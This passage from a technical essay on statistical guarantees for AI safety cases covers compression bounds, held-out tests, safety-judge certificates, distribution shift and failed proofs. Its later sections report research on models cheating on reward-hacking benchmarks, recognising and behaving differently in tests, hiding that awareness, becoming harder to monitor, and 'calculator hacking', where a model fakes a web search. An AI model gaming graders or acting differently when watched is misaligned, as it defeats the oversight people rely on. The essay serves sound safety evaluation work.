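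Leaving the base model out of the description is valid only if the base model does not depend on the training prompts. Several of the datasets are public, so the base model's developers may have included some of the same problems in its original training data. If they did, the theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid this difficulty by counting the bits of the entire model. Zhu and colleagues also worked with only 4 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the same compression would work on much larger models.

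### Average performance and harm

All of these bounds limit an average loss or an error rate, neither of which measures harm. Harmful text can be as predictable as any other text, and predicting it well lowers a model's log loss. In the programming task, a program that passes its unit tests counts as correct even if it has a security hole the tests do not cover.

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues allows any score with a fixed range, including one for harm if someone can check for harm reliably. Suppose the programming model gave no harmful answers to its 504,885 training prompts. The version of the PAC-Bayes bound that Madras and colleagues used for their prompts is much tighter when the sample error is zero, and it would limit the harm rate to about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million with the same 3,426-bit update would require about 5 billion prompts.

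## Does a bound from training data add anything to a held-out test?

A developer can put an upper limit on a model's error without a compression bound by running the model on labelled examples that nobody used to train or choose it, counting the mistakes and calculating a confidence limit. This held-out test works for a model of any size, needs no short description of its weights and usually gives a tighter limit than a compression bound does. Defenders of training-data bounds reply that labelled data may be too scarce to set aside, and that a bound might explain why a model generalises, whereas a test only shows that it does.

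### Calculating the held-out limit

Hoeffding's inequality applies directly here, because the model does not depend on the test examples. With n examples and a failure probability of β:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/β)/(2n))

This is simple but needlessly loose when errors are rare. For the pharmacy's 59 urgent messages with no misses, it gives a limit of 16%, while the direct calculation gave 5%.

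A tighter version uses kl(e, p), the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with error rates e and p. If a model's true error is p, the chance of seeing a test error of e or lower (for e below p) is at most exp(−n × kl(e, p)). The limit is therefore the largest p for which kl(e, p) ≤ ln(1/β)/n. With no mistakes, this limit is 1 − β^(1/n), as in the pharmacy calculation. One can also skip the inequality and find the p at which the exact binomial probability of seeing the observed number of mistakes or fewer equals β.

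Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes on 196 test examples, an error rate of 20.4%. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 29.2% on the true error rate, the KL version gives 28.0%, and the exact binomial gives 25.7%.

### Certificates for safety judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner make the best recent case for training-data bounds. They studied five safety judges, which are models that classify prompts or other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. They adapted these judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four datasets and computed a bound (a "certificate") for each adapted judge from its own training data.

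The description covers only the adaptor, the small set of changes to a frozen base model. Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, can learn as little as one number per layer. For a 32-layer model, storing each number in 2 bits and sharing one 16-bit scale among them takes 80 bits, plus a few more for details such as the random seed. Their bound is equivalent to:

kl(training error, true error) ≤ (C ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/β))/n

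C is the length of the description in bits, including a few bits to state that length. This is the held-out formula with a larger numerator, which at 95% confidence is about 70 for an 80-bit adaptor, compared with about 3 for a held-out test. To get a limit of 1%, a judge that makes no mistakes would need 299 held-out examples or about 7,000 training examples.

The table covers the judge with 1 billion parameters. The last column comes from applying the exact binomial calculation to the reported test errors of the LoRA-GT judges and the sizes of the test sets.

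| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT | Held-out limit, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 196 | 11.2% | 20.4% | 39.4% | 25.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 336 | 11.0% | 16.4% | 29.7% | 20.1% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 1,925 | 11.8% | 28.7% | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 33,396 | 14.6% | 21.3% | 22.6% | 21.7% |

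The certificates are good by the standards of the field. On BeaverTails, the certificate is only 1.3 percentage points above the test error. But the held-out limit is lower than the certificate in every row, and it uses between a fifteenth and a quarter as many examples.

Compression also reduces accuracy. Standard LoRA adaptors, which developers would normally use, take 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and Lamb and colleagues report vacuous certificates for them on every dataset. Yet standard LoRA had the lowest test error for all five judges on all four datasets, although the comparison slightly favours it because the reported LoRA adaptors were the ones that did best on the test set. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher, depending on the judge. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally small, which is fair for many of the judges but not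 for the 1-billion-parameter judge on Aegis, whose error more than doubled. Most of the loss came from allowing the adaptor so few numbers, and rounding them added little.

### When labelled data are scarce

The table somewhat favours the held-out limits, because they used test examples in addition to the training data. Lamb and colleagues also compared the two methods on a fixed supply of labelled examples, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training set. With very little held out, the certificates were lower, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out limits became lower once around 10% of the set was held out on those two datasets, and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

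Those thresholds are about 80, 130 and 290 examples. The certificates' large advantage with the smallest test sets is less impressive than it looks, because 1% of Egida is eight examples, too few to base a safety case on.

Setting examples aside could still make the model worse. In a further experiment, Lamb and colleagues compared two ways of choosing LoRA-GT settings. The first trained on all the data and used the certificate to choose, while the second trained on 90% of the data and used error on the held-out 10%. Averaged over the four datasets, test error was 21.7% when choosing by the certificate and 20.9% when choosing by held-out error. The difference is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that losing a tenth of the training data did any harm.

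### Using the same test twice

The held-out limit assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the model. The standard LoRA result on Egida breaks this assumption because the adaptor was the best of six on the test set. The result corresponds to 22 mistakes in 196, which would give a limit of 15.6% for a single model. Dividing the 5% failure probability among the six raises the limit to 17.7%. This is still less than half the certificate for the compressed judge, and it applies to a more accurate model.

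Choosing the best model from a list drawn up in advance loosens the bound only a little. With 2,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 2.7 percentage points to the test error for one model and 5.0 points for the best of 1,000. The margin grows more when a developer looks at each result before building the next model, because the bound then has to cover every model that any sequence of results could have led to. If a developer tests 20 models in turn and learns only whether each passed, there are about a million possible models and the margin is 6.5 points. If the developer sees the exact number of mistakes each time, the margin rises to 19 points.

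The compression argument applies here too, with the record of test results as the description of the model. If a test is used only once, no earlier results have influenced the model, so the description has zero bits. Each result that influences the next model adds bits, until the test set is in effect training data. The margins are for the worst case, and ordinary reuse may do much less damage, but the reused test can't be used to show that. A safety case can avoid the problem if someone other than the developer keeps the final test set and reports only a pass or a fail.

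With a training-data bound, choosing among 1,000 settings adds only 10 bits to the description, even if the developer looks at each result before trying the next.

### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

The other defence is that a held-out test gives no understanding. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls the test-set bound "essentially silent" when viewed as a theory, because it cannot predict what would happen with a deeper network or twice the data. A good theory could, and a safety case might use those predictions to argue that a model will keep working after a change. Several studies have tested whether existing bounds can make such predictions.

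Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers with different depths, widths, learning rates and other settings. They computed about 40 complexity measures, many taken from generalisation bounds, and checked whether networks with higher complexity had larger gaps between training and test error. They scored each measure by rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed ordering of the networks to 1 for a perfect one. A well-known bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input scored −0.54, so networks with higher values of the bound tended to generalise better. The best measures were based on sharpness, which is how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error. One of these scored 0.48. For comparison, the true gap with a little noise added scored 0.71.

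A correlation averages over many settings, which can hide failures, and Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory should be judged by where it fails. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting and tested whether each of 24 measures predicted which network would generalise better. Every measure had at least one change of setting for which its prediction was always wrong. Most measures did predict the effect of more training data, and some PAC-Bayes measures also worked for many of the other changes. A safety case could use a measure within a range where someone has checked it, but the evidence would then be the results of those checks.

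Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, show that part of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible images, a network has learned the labels of 500, and the labels could follow any pattern at all. The network's guesses for the other 500 might all be right, for an error of 0%, or half might be wrong, for an error of 25% over all 1,000. The training data and the network are identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only these must be at least 12.5 percentage points off in one of them. They prove that such failures affect a large share of the combinations of learning method and labelling, not just a few contrived ones. Even a bound designed for a specific training algorithm can't be tight on every data distribution if the algorithm learns certain patterns well from too little data to determine the answer.

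The first result does not apply to a held-out test, because the test brings in new labels. The theorems also allow bounds that are tight on particular kinds of data, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state which kinds. They acknowledge that one can check whether a bound is tight for a given trained model. A safety case needs only this check, so their result is a much stronger objection to a universal theory of generalisation than to the BeaverTails certificate.

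Compression bounds are newer than most of the measures in these studies. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) disputes some researchers' claim that the tightness of these bounds is evidence that they explain generalisation. It splits one such bound for image classifiers into the compressed network's training error and a penalty for its description length. The penalty hardly changed as the training set grew. The compressed network's training error was large, rose towards its test error, and made up most of the bound. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound may measure the quality of the compression rather than how the original network generalises.

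A network with a short description cannot fit random labels, so its moderate error on real labels seems to show that the data contain a simple pattern. This explains the compressed network's performance, but the original network, which fits its training data almost perfectly, could be relying on much more than that pattern.

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the data. It ranked datasets by difficulty correctly and tracked the improvement that came with more data, which makes it the best of the bounds as an explanation. But it is a poor certificate, because it ignores how the network was optimised and covers a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the data, not the one a developer would deploy.

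Lamb and colleagues found that adaptors with shorter descriptions had tighter certificates in 39 of 40 comparisons, which is some evidence for the explanatory view. This is not surprising, since description length is part of the formula. However, the adaptors with the longest descriptions made the fewest mistakes, so choosing the shortest would not have selected the best judge.

### The certified model and the deployed one

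A developer might certify a compressed judge but deploy the more accurate original. The certificate then doesn't bound the deployed judge's error unless someone also bounds how often the two disagree. If they disagree on at most a share τ of inputs, the original's error is at most the certified limit plus τ.

Measuring disagreement between two classifiers needs fresh inputs but no labels, so this route is attractive when labelling is expensive. If the two agree on all 299 fresh inputs, τ is below 1% with 95% confidence. But the route only works if the compressed version is a close copy. On Aegis, the 1-billion-parameter judge has a test error of 11.8% with standard LoRA and 28.7% with LoRA-GT, so the two versions must disagree on at least 16.9% of the test examples. Adding that to the certificate of 31.6% gives an error limit of more than 48%. Testing the standard LoRA judge directly on the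 1,925 held-out examples gives a limit of about 14%, even after allowing for the choice among six adaptors.

The deployed model can differ from the certified one even when the stored weights are identical. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) points out that the precision of a model's intermediate values, or of its memory of earlier tokens, can change what it computes. The paper proposes bounds that treat implementations with the same behaviour as one, so a developer can switch between them without losing the guarantee. If the implementations have been seen to match only on the original sample, the method compares them on fresh inputs and adds a term for possible disagreement, much like τ.

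A held-out test has the same weakness if the deployed model differs from the one tested. This happens when a developer tests a model in research software but serves it with faster software at lower precision. Another common cause is retraining on all the data, including the test examples, after the test. In both cases, the developer can fix the problem by running a held-out test on the final system, which is straightforward. A training-data bound would need a short description of that system, and nobody has one for most models in use.

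### Matching the bound to the claim

For a sub-claim about the average error of one finished system, a held-out test is better evidence than a training-data bound whenever the developer can set aside a few hundred labelled examples. A test can also target one kind of error. The figures for the safety judges count false alarms and missed unsafe outputs together, but a safety case would depend mostly on the misses. A tester can collect only unsafe examples and put an upper bound on the miss rate. A training-data bound can do this too, but its sample size n is then the number of unsafe examples in the training set, which may be small.

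A training-data bound is more useful when there are many models and few labels for each. Suppose a company lets 500 clinics adapt a judge to their own rules, with about 1,000 labelled examples per clinic, and releases an adaptor only if its certificate is below 35%. No clinic has to set data aside, and the rule applies however the clinic trained its adaptor. But each certificate can fail with probability 5%, so on average up to 25 of the 500 could be wrong. A limit of 35% is also acceptable only if something else catches the judge's mistakes.

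A bound from training data can also serve as a check when an assessor doubts the held-out test, perhaps because the developer has used it for months or the examples have leaked. The assessor can recompute the bound from the adaptor and the training data, provided the developer fixed the coding scheme before seeing those data. The base model must also be independent of the training data. A held-out test has the same requirement for its own examples, because a base model that has seen them can do well by remembering them. A developer may compute both the bound and the limit from the held-out test and quote the lower one, as long as their failure probabilities add up to no more than 5%.

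## What do these bounds say when deployment differs from the test data?

Held-out limits and generalisation bounds rely on the i.i.d. assumption, so they no longer limit a model's error when it meets different kinds of cases in deployment. Some theorems extend a test result to a different distribution by adding a term for the distance between the two distributions. For language models this distance is usually unknown, and in recent measurements it was close to its maximum for many safety tests.

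### From July to January

The pharmacy's 59 urgent messages, with no misses, gave a limit of 5% on the miss rate. Suppose that three patients wrote all of them, about twenty each, and that the model either catches all of one person's messages or misses all of them, depending on how that person writes. The test then has three independent observations instead of 59, and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

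Now suppose the 59 messages were independent, but the chain collected them in July and wants a limit for January. Treat each case as an urgent message together with the model's answer. "The model marks the message as routine" is then an event, and each month's distribution gives it a probability. The two miss rates therefore cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the months:

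failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate under test + total variation distance

If 10% of January's urgent messages are about flu complications that nobody mentioned in July, and the rest follow July's pattern, the distance is 0.1. The limit on the miss rate rises from 5% to 15%, which is above the 10% tolerance. The true rate may be much lower, at most 5.5% if the model misses one in ten of the flu messages. But July's results are equally consistent with a model that misses all of them, and its overall rate could be as high as 14.5%.

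The bound adds the distance between the test and deployment data to the failure rate, so it is of little use for rare failures. A distance of 0.001 would be hard to notice, yet it allows another 1,000 failures per million cases. A limit on ratios, like the one that worked for comparing two policies, is more useful for rare failures. If no kind of case becomes more than twice as common in deployment, no failure rate can more than double. But no such limit exists when deployment brings something entirely new, like the flu messages.

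Both limits also require knowing the distance between the test and deployment distributions. Samples can show that two distributions are far apart, but showing that they are close requires strong assumptions. Two batches of free-text messages would have almost no messages in common even if they came from the same source, so nobody can compare the probabilities message by message.

### The term that needs deployment labels

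Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, replaced total variation distance with something that unlabelled data can estimate. For a set of possible yes-or-no classifiers, they proved:

deployment error ≤ test error + D + λ

D is the largest difference, for any pair of classifiers in the set, between how often they disagree in deployment and how often they disagree under test. λ is the lowest sum of test and deployment error rates that any single classifier in the set achieves.

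To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, the model can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher in deployment than under test, and under test they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The model's deployment error is therefore at most its test error plus D plus g's error rates under test and in deployment, which sum to λ.

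Estimating D requires only unlabeled messages. But it works poorly for large neural networks, because a set of classifiers flexible enough to fit random labels will contain a pair that disagree on every sampled January message and agree on every sampled July message, which puts the estimated D at its maximum of 1.

λ is a more basic problem. Suppose new medical guidance reclassifies a certain drug reaction from routine to urgent, and messages about it make up 4% of traffic. Patients write exactly what they wrote before, so D is zero. A model that reproduced the old labels perfectly now has an error of 4%. λ is also 4%, because any classifier that sees only the text must be wrong about these messages either before the change or after it. The bound is exact in this example, but nobody could have calculated it without labels from after the change. People who apply the theorem usually assume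 that λ is small, and a safety case would have to defend that assumption separately.

### Prediction sets under shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the correct answer at a proven rate, called coverage. To get 90% coverage, the pharmacy takes 99 labelled messages that were not used in training. It scores each message by the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, and uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new message, the set contains every answer that, if correct, would give the message a score at or below the threshold. If the set contains both "urgent" and "routine", the pharmacy can send the message straight to a pharmacist.

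The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 messages and the new one is equally likely. The new message's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. This holds even for a bad model, which produces more sets containing both answers. But the 90% is an average over messages, so the overdose messages could all be in the other 10%.

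Under distribution shift, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most the total variation distance, for the same reason as before. With a distance of 0.1, a 90% guarantee becomes 80%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the full 90% by weighting the 99 messages by how much more or less common each kind is in deployment. Their method requires knowing those ratios and assumes that the correct answer to a given message has not changed, which is false in the drug-reaction example.

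In 2021 Gibbs and Candès published a method that requires no assumption about the data. It makes the sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. With a step size of 0.005 and a 90% target, average coverage over 10,000 messages is within about 1.8 percentage points of the target, whatever patients write. However, someone has to supply the correct answer after every message. The method can also reach its average by giving both answers for some messages and no answer for others, and the misses may cluster in a single week.

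### Rebuilt tests and identical scores

The best-known early measurements of how much accuracy changes in practice come from image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. Chance cannot explain the loss, because the original test had 50,000 images, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about half a point. Years of reusing the same test probably don't explain it either, because the ranking of the classifiers barely changed and the best ones tended to lose less.

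A year later, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop in accuracy to a subtle statistical bias in how the new team had matched the images' difficulty. After correcting for it, they estimated that 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This is reassuring about the classifiers but less so about testing, because a careful team tried to copy a distribution and missed by enough to change accuracy by several points.

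In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained several versions of the same system, changing only the random seed. Classifiers for diabetic eye disease scored almost the same on the standard held-out test, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. A bound computed from that test would therefore have been nearly identical for all of these classifiers.

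A recent result for language models looks similar. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's models on a benchmark of environments that tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression is that outside the benchmark's traps, the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often. The threefold difference in benchmark scores may therefore not carry over to other settings, though peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

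Usage also changes while a model is deployed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 models. For a typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may explain part of this, but whatever the cause, a safety case that relies on a rate measured in one month has the problem that the rate may not hold in later months.

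### Tests that a model can recognise

Safety tests often look different from real use, and a classifier that can tell them apart puts a lower limit on the distance between them. Let a be the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on test cases and its accuracy on deployment cases:

a = ½ × (share of test cases labelled "test" + 1 − share of deployment cases labelled "test")

If the balanced accuracy is a, the share of cases labelled "test" differs by 2a − 1 between testing and deployment. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, so it is at least 2a − 1. At a balanced accuracy of 95%, the distance is at least 0.9. Even if a model never failed in testing, the transfer bound would then not rule out failure in 90% of real cases.

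Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it was a test or real use. They also checked the reasoning of the copy that had produced each record for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and, more broadly, for reasoning about how it was being overseen. In the table, "simulated deployment" means real conversations in which the model wrote a new final reply.

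| Source of the records | Detector answers "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

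In every group of traditional tests, the detector labeled at least 98.9% as "test". Its balanced accuracy was therefore at least about 97%, which puts each group's distance from real use at about 0.94 or more. Because this figure is a lower bound, a better estimate of the distance could not make the transfer bound useful.

This removes the guarantee without showing that the model behaves worse in deployment. The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Total variation distance counts these features in full even if they are unrelated to whether the model fails. Leaving them out would require knowing that failures in deployment are unrelated to them, which the test results can't establish. More generally, a model can pass every feasible test and still act differently on special inputs that no tester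 tries.

The first column shows what a detector can work out when asked. The other two columns are closer to what the model considered while working, and their values are much lower for some tests. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, so its written reasoning gives at best a partial count of how often this happens.

Some measurements of evaluation awareness cover only tests, not real tasks. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute (AISI) results from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. This rate alone doesn't bound the distance between test and deployment data, because a suspicious model might also take 80% of real tasks for tests. Although the newer model recognized evaluations more often, it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions,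 down from 11% for its predecessor.

Monitoring an agent during deployment avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of models before release, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

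### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is testing them. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

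Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told an agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The tests in this study therefore gave pessimistic estimates of real use, but we could not assume in a safety case that the same holds for another model or test.

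Peralice's experiment fits this pattern. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating in one environment from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's cheating went from 57% to 53%. The line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a test, so the drop may be due more to the stated objective than to awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described the more worrying direction, in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour. Adding awareness reduced it.

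Anthropic has also tried to count the cases in which evaluation awareness affected a model's choices. It examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and had a judge score whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

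Without such an estimate, a cautious assessor would have to treat every affected choice as a possible failure. If the scores were accurate and the other transcripts would have come out the same, the failure rate without awareness could be up to 43 percentage points higher than the observed rate. This limit is tighter than the detector's 94 points but would still far exceed most tolerances. It is also not a theorem about the model, because it depends on a judge's reading of internal states.

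### Testing on real traffic

The obvious response is to make the test cases resemble deployment. In an account of safety for long-running models, OpenAI argues that evaluations should match the kinds and lengths of task found in real use. It built tests from incidents it had observed, and found that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in production.

Williams and colleagues go further and sample the tests from deployment itself. They take a random set of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then count each kind of misbehaviour, which gives the developer a forecast to check after release. In the table, the detector labelled these conversations "test" about as often as it did real ones. This is encouraging but does not prove that the distance is small, because a better detector might find a difference.

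The forecasts were informative but uneven. Where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the eventual rate. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

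The worst error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the eventual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A safety case that multiplied every forecast by five would still have underestimated this rate. Even so, the forecast was more useful than a transfer bound, which would have put the limit at about 1,000 per 100,000 with a distance of only 0.01.

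Williams and colleagues found that differences between the simulated and real software contributed more to these errors than changes in what users wrote. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Older conversations from a public dataset gave an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ones.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because tool results depend on files and services outside the conversation. One solution is to have a second model simulate the tools' responses. A judge shown a real run and a simulated one side by side initially mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the simulator gained access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only network services.

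Sampling from past traffic has two limits that better software would not remove. A new model may attract new uses or come with new tools, so past conversations may not cover how people will use it. The sample is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### New labels for a new distribution

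If labelled cases from the new distribution are available, there is no need for a transfer bound. Zhu and colleagues, whose compression bound limited a fine-tuned model's accuracy on problems like its training problems, also give a theorem for problems from elsewhere. With m′ new problems and k sampled answers to each, and with probability at least 1 − δ:

true accuracy on the new distribution ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2m′))

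The bound no longer depends on the model's description length, because the model is fixed before anyone looks at the new problems. The theorem is in effect a held-out test on the new distribution. With 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, its margin at 95% confidence is 2.4 percentage points. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly, with each problem's average score as a single observation, gives a tighter margin of 1.9 points.

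Zhu and colleagues used the theorem to compute lower limits on the accuracy of each of their four students on the other three subjects. All twelve limits were non-vacuous, and nine were above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student's limit on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while the database student's limit on mathematics was 4 points below. No student from another subject had a limit above 13% on database queries. The original compression bounds could not show these differences, since they apply only to the subject each student trained on.

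The same approach works after a change to the system. Lamb and colleagues state that their certificates for safety judges assume a fixed generator and must be recalculated after any change that alters the certified distribution. A developer who updates the monitored model every month would therefore need new labelled outputs every month, and would have no valid certificate between each update and the recalculation.

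The pharmacy can get labels with little extra work, because a pharmacist already reads every message that the model marks as routine. Suppose 300 urgent messages arrive in the first two weeks of January, and the pharmacist finds that the model missed six of them. If the messages are independent, the exact binomial upper limit on the January miss rate is 3.9%, which is well within the 10% tolerance and requires no assumption about July. That limit covers only the mix of messages in those two weeks, so the chain would have to repeat the count as the season changes. If it wants all the limits to hold together, it would also have to divide its 5% failure probability among the repeats.

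## Where have proven guarantees failed or held in deployed systems?

Cryptography, nuclear power and aviation have relied on proofs and worst-case calculations for decades, so there is a record of how such guarantees turn out. They fail for four main reasons: the software differs from what the theorem describes, the theorem leaves out something that matters, the proof contains a mistake, or the proven bound is too weak to support the claim. Some guarantees have held up well even though their bounds were far from the true values.

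### Wrong implementation: too little noise

Differential privacy limits how much a single training example can affect a trained model. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if including any one example multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. Training methods usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on an update and adding random noise in proportion to the cap.

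In 2022 Stevens and colleagues published a new version of this method, with a proof and open-source code. A model trained with it classified handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at ε = 0.21, which beat the state of the art by a factor of 30. At that ε, if equal numbers of models are trained with and without a certain image, an attacker who guesses that a model was trained on the image should be right at most about 1.23 times as often as wrong.

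Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested this in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). They trained 100,000 models on the ordinary data and another 100,000 on the same data with one mislabelled image added. They then guessed that a model had been trained with the image whenever its loss on that image was low. They guessed this for 4.9% of the models trained with the image and 0.17% of those trained without it, a ratio of 28. After allowing for chance, they were nearly certain that ε was above 2.79.

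The error was in the code, not the proof. The code accounted for the batch size twice, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match the theory, which makes the model significantly less accurate. The audit could have used much less compute, since 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence.

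Similar mistakes are common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 12 open-source privacy libraries that found 13 violations. The audit tool runs a program twice with the same random numbers, on datasets that differ in one person's record, and checks whether the data differ between the runs by more than the code assumes. According to the paper, most violations in practice come from how programmers connect the components, and few come from the components that add the noise.

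A differential privacy audit can refute a guarantee but cannot confirm one. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that audits give only lower bounds on the privacy loss, and these may be well below the true value. A safety case needs the proof to establish the upper bound and the audit to catch gross errors in the code.

### Wrong implementation: rounded arithmetic

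A robustness certificate for an image classifier guarantees that the classifier will give an image the same label after any change smaller than a certain size. One method calculates a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how quickly the gap between the scores of two classes can shrink as the image changes. If the gap is 3, the constant is 5 and the image changes by at most 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label stays the same.

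This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2^24 and then subtracting 2^24 gives 0 instead of 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verifier that ignores rounding can certify images whose labels do change. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested was reliable for deployed networks, because a network's output also depends on the hardware and the order of additions.

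Lipschitz constants usually overestimate how fast a network's scores can change. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this looseness leaves enough room for rounding errors, using a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. In three ordinarily trained networks, a search found no false certificates for input changes of the usual sizes. It found them only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter. But an adversary who controlled a network's weights could enlarge the rounding errors without affecting the certificates. In three networks altered this way, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates were false, and accuracy hardly changed.

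The looseness therefore protected the ordinary networks, but by luck, since the certifier did not account for rounding errors. Murray's repair calculates a separate limit on these errors and requires the gap between scores to cover both limits. On most of the networks tested, this removes few certificates. A rival tool that also accounts for rounding was so conservative that it certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Murray proved the new theory in a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified code, so it may still contain implementation errors.

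### Wrong model: Wi-Fi's secure handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. A 2005 proof by He and colleagues showed that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms each party's identity to the other. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as the phone never encrypts two messages with the same key and counter value.

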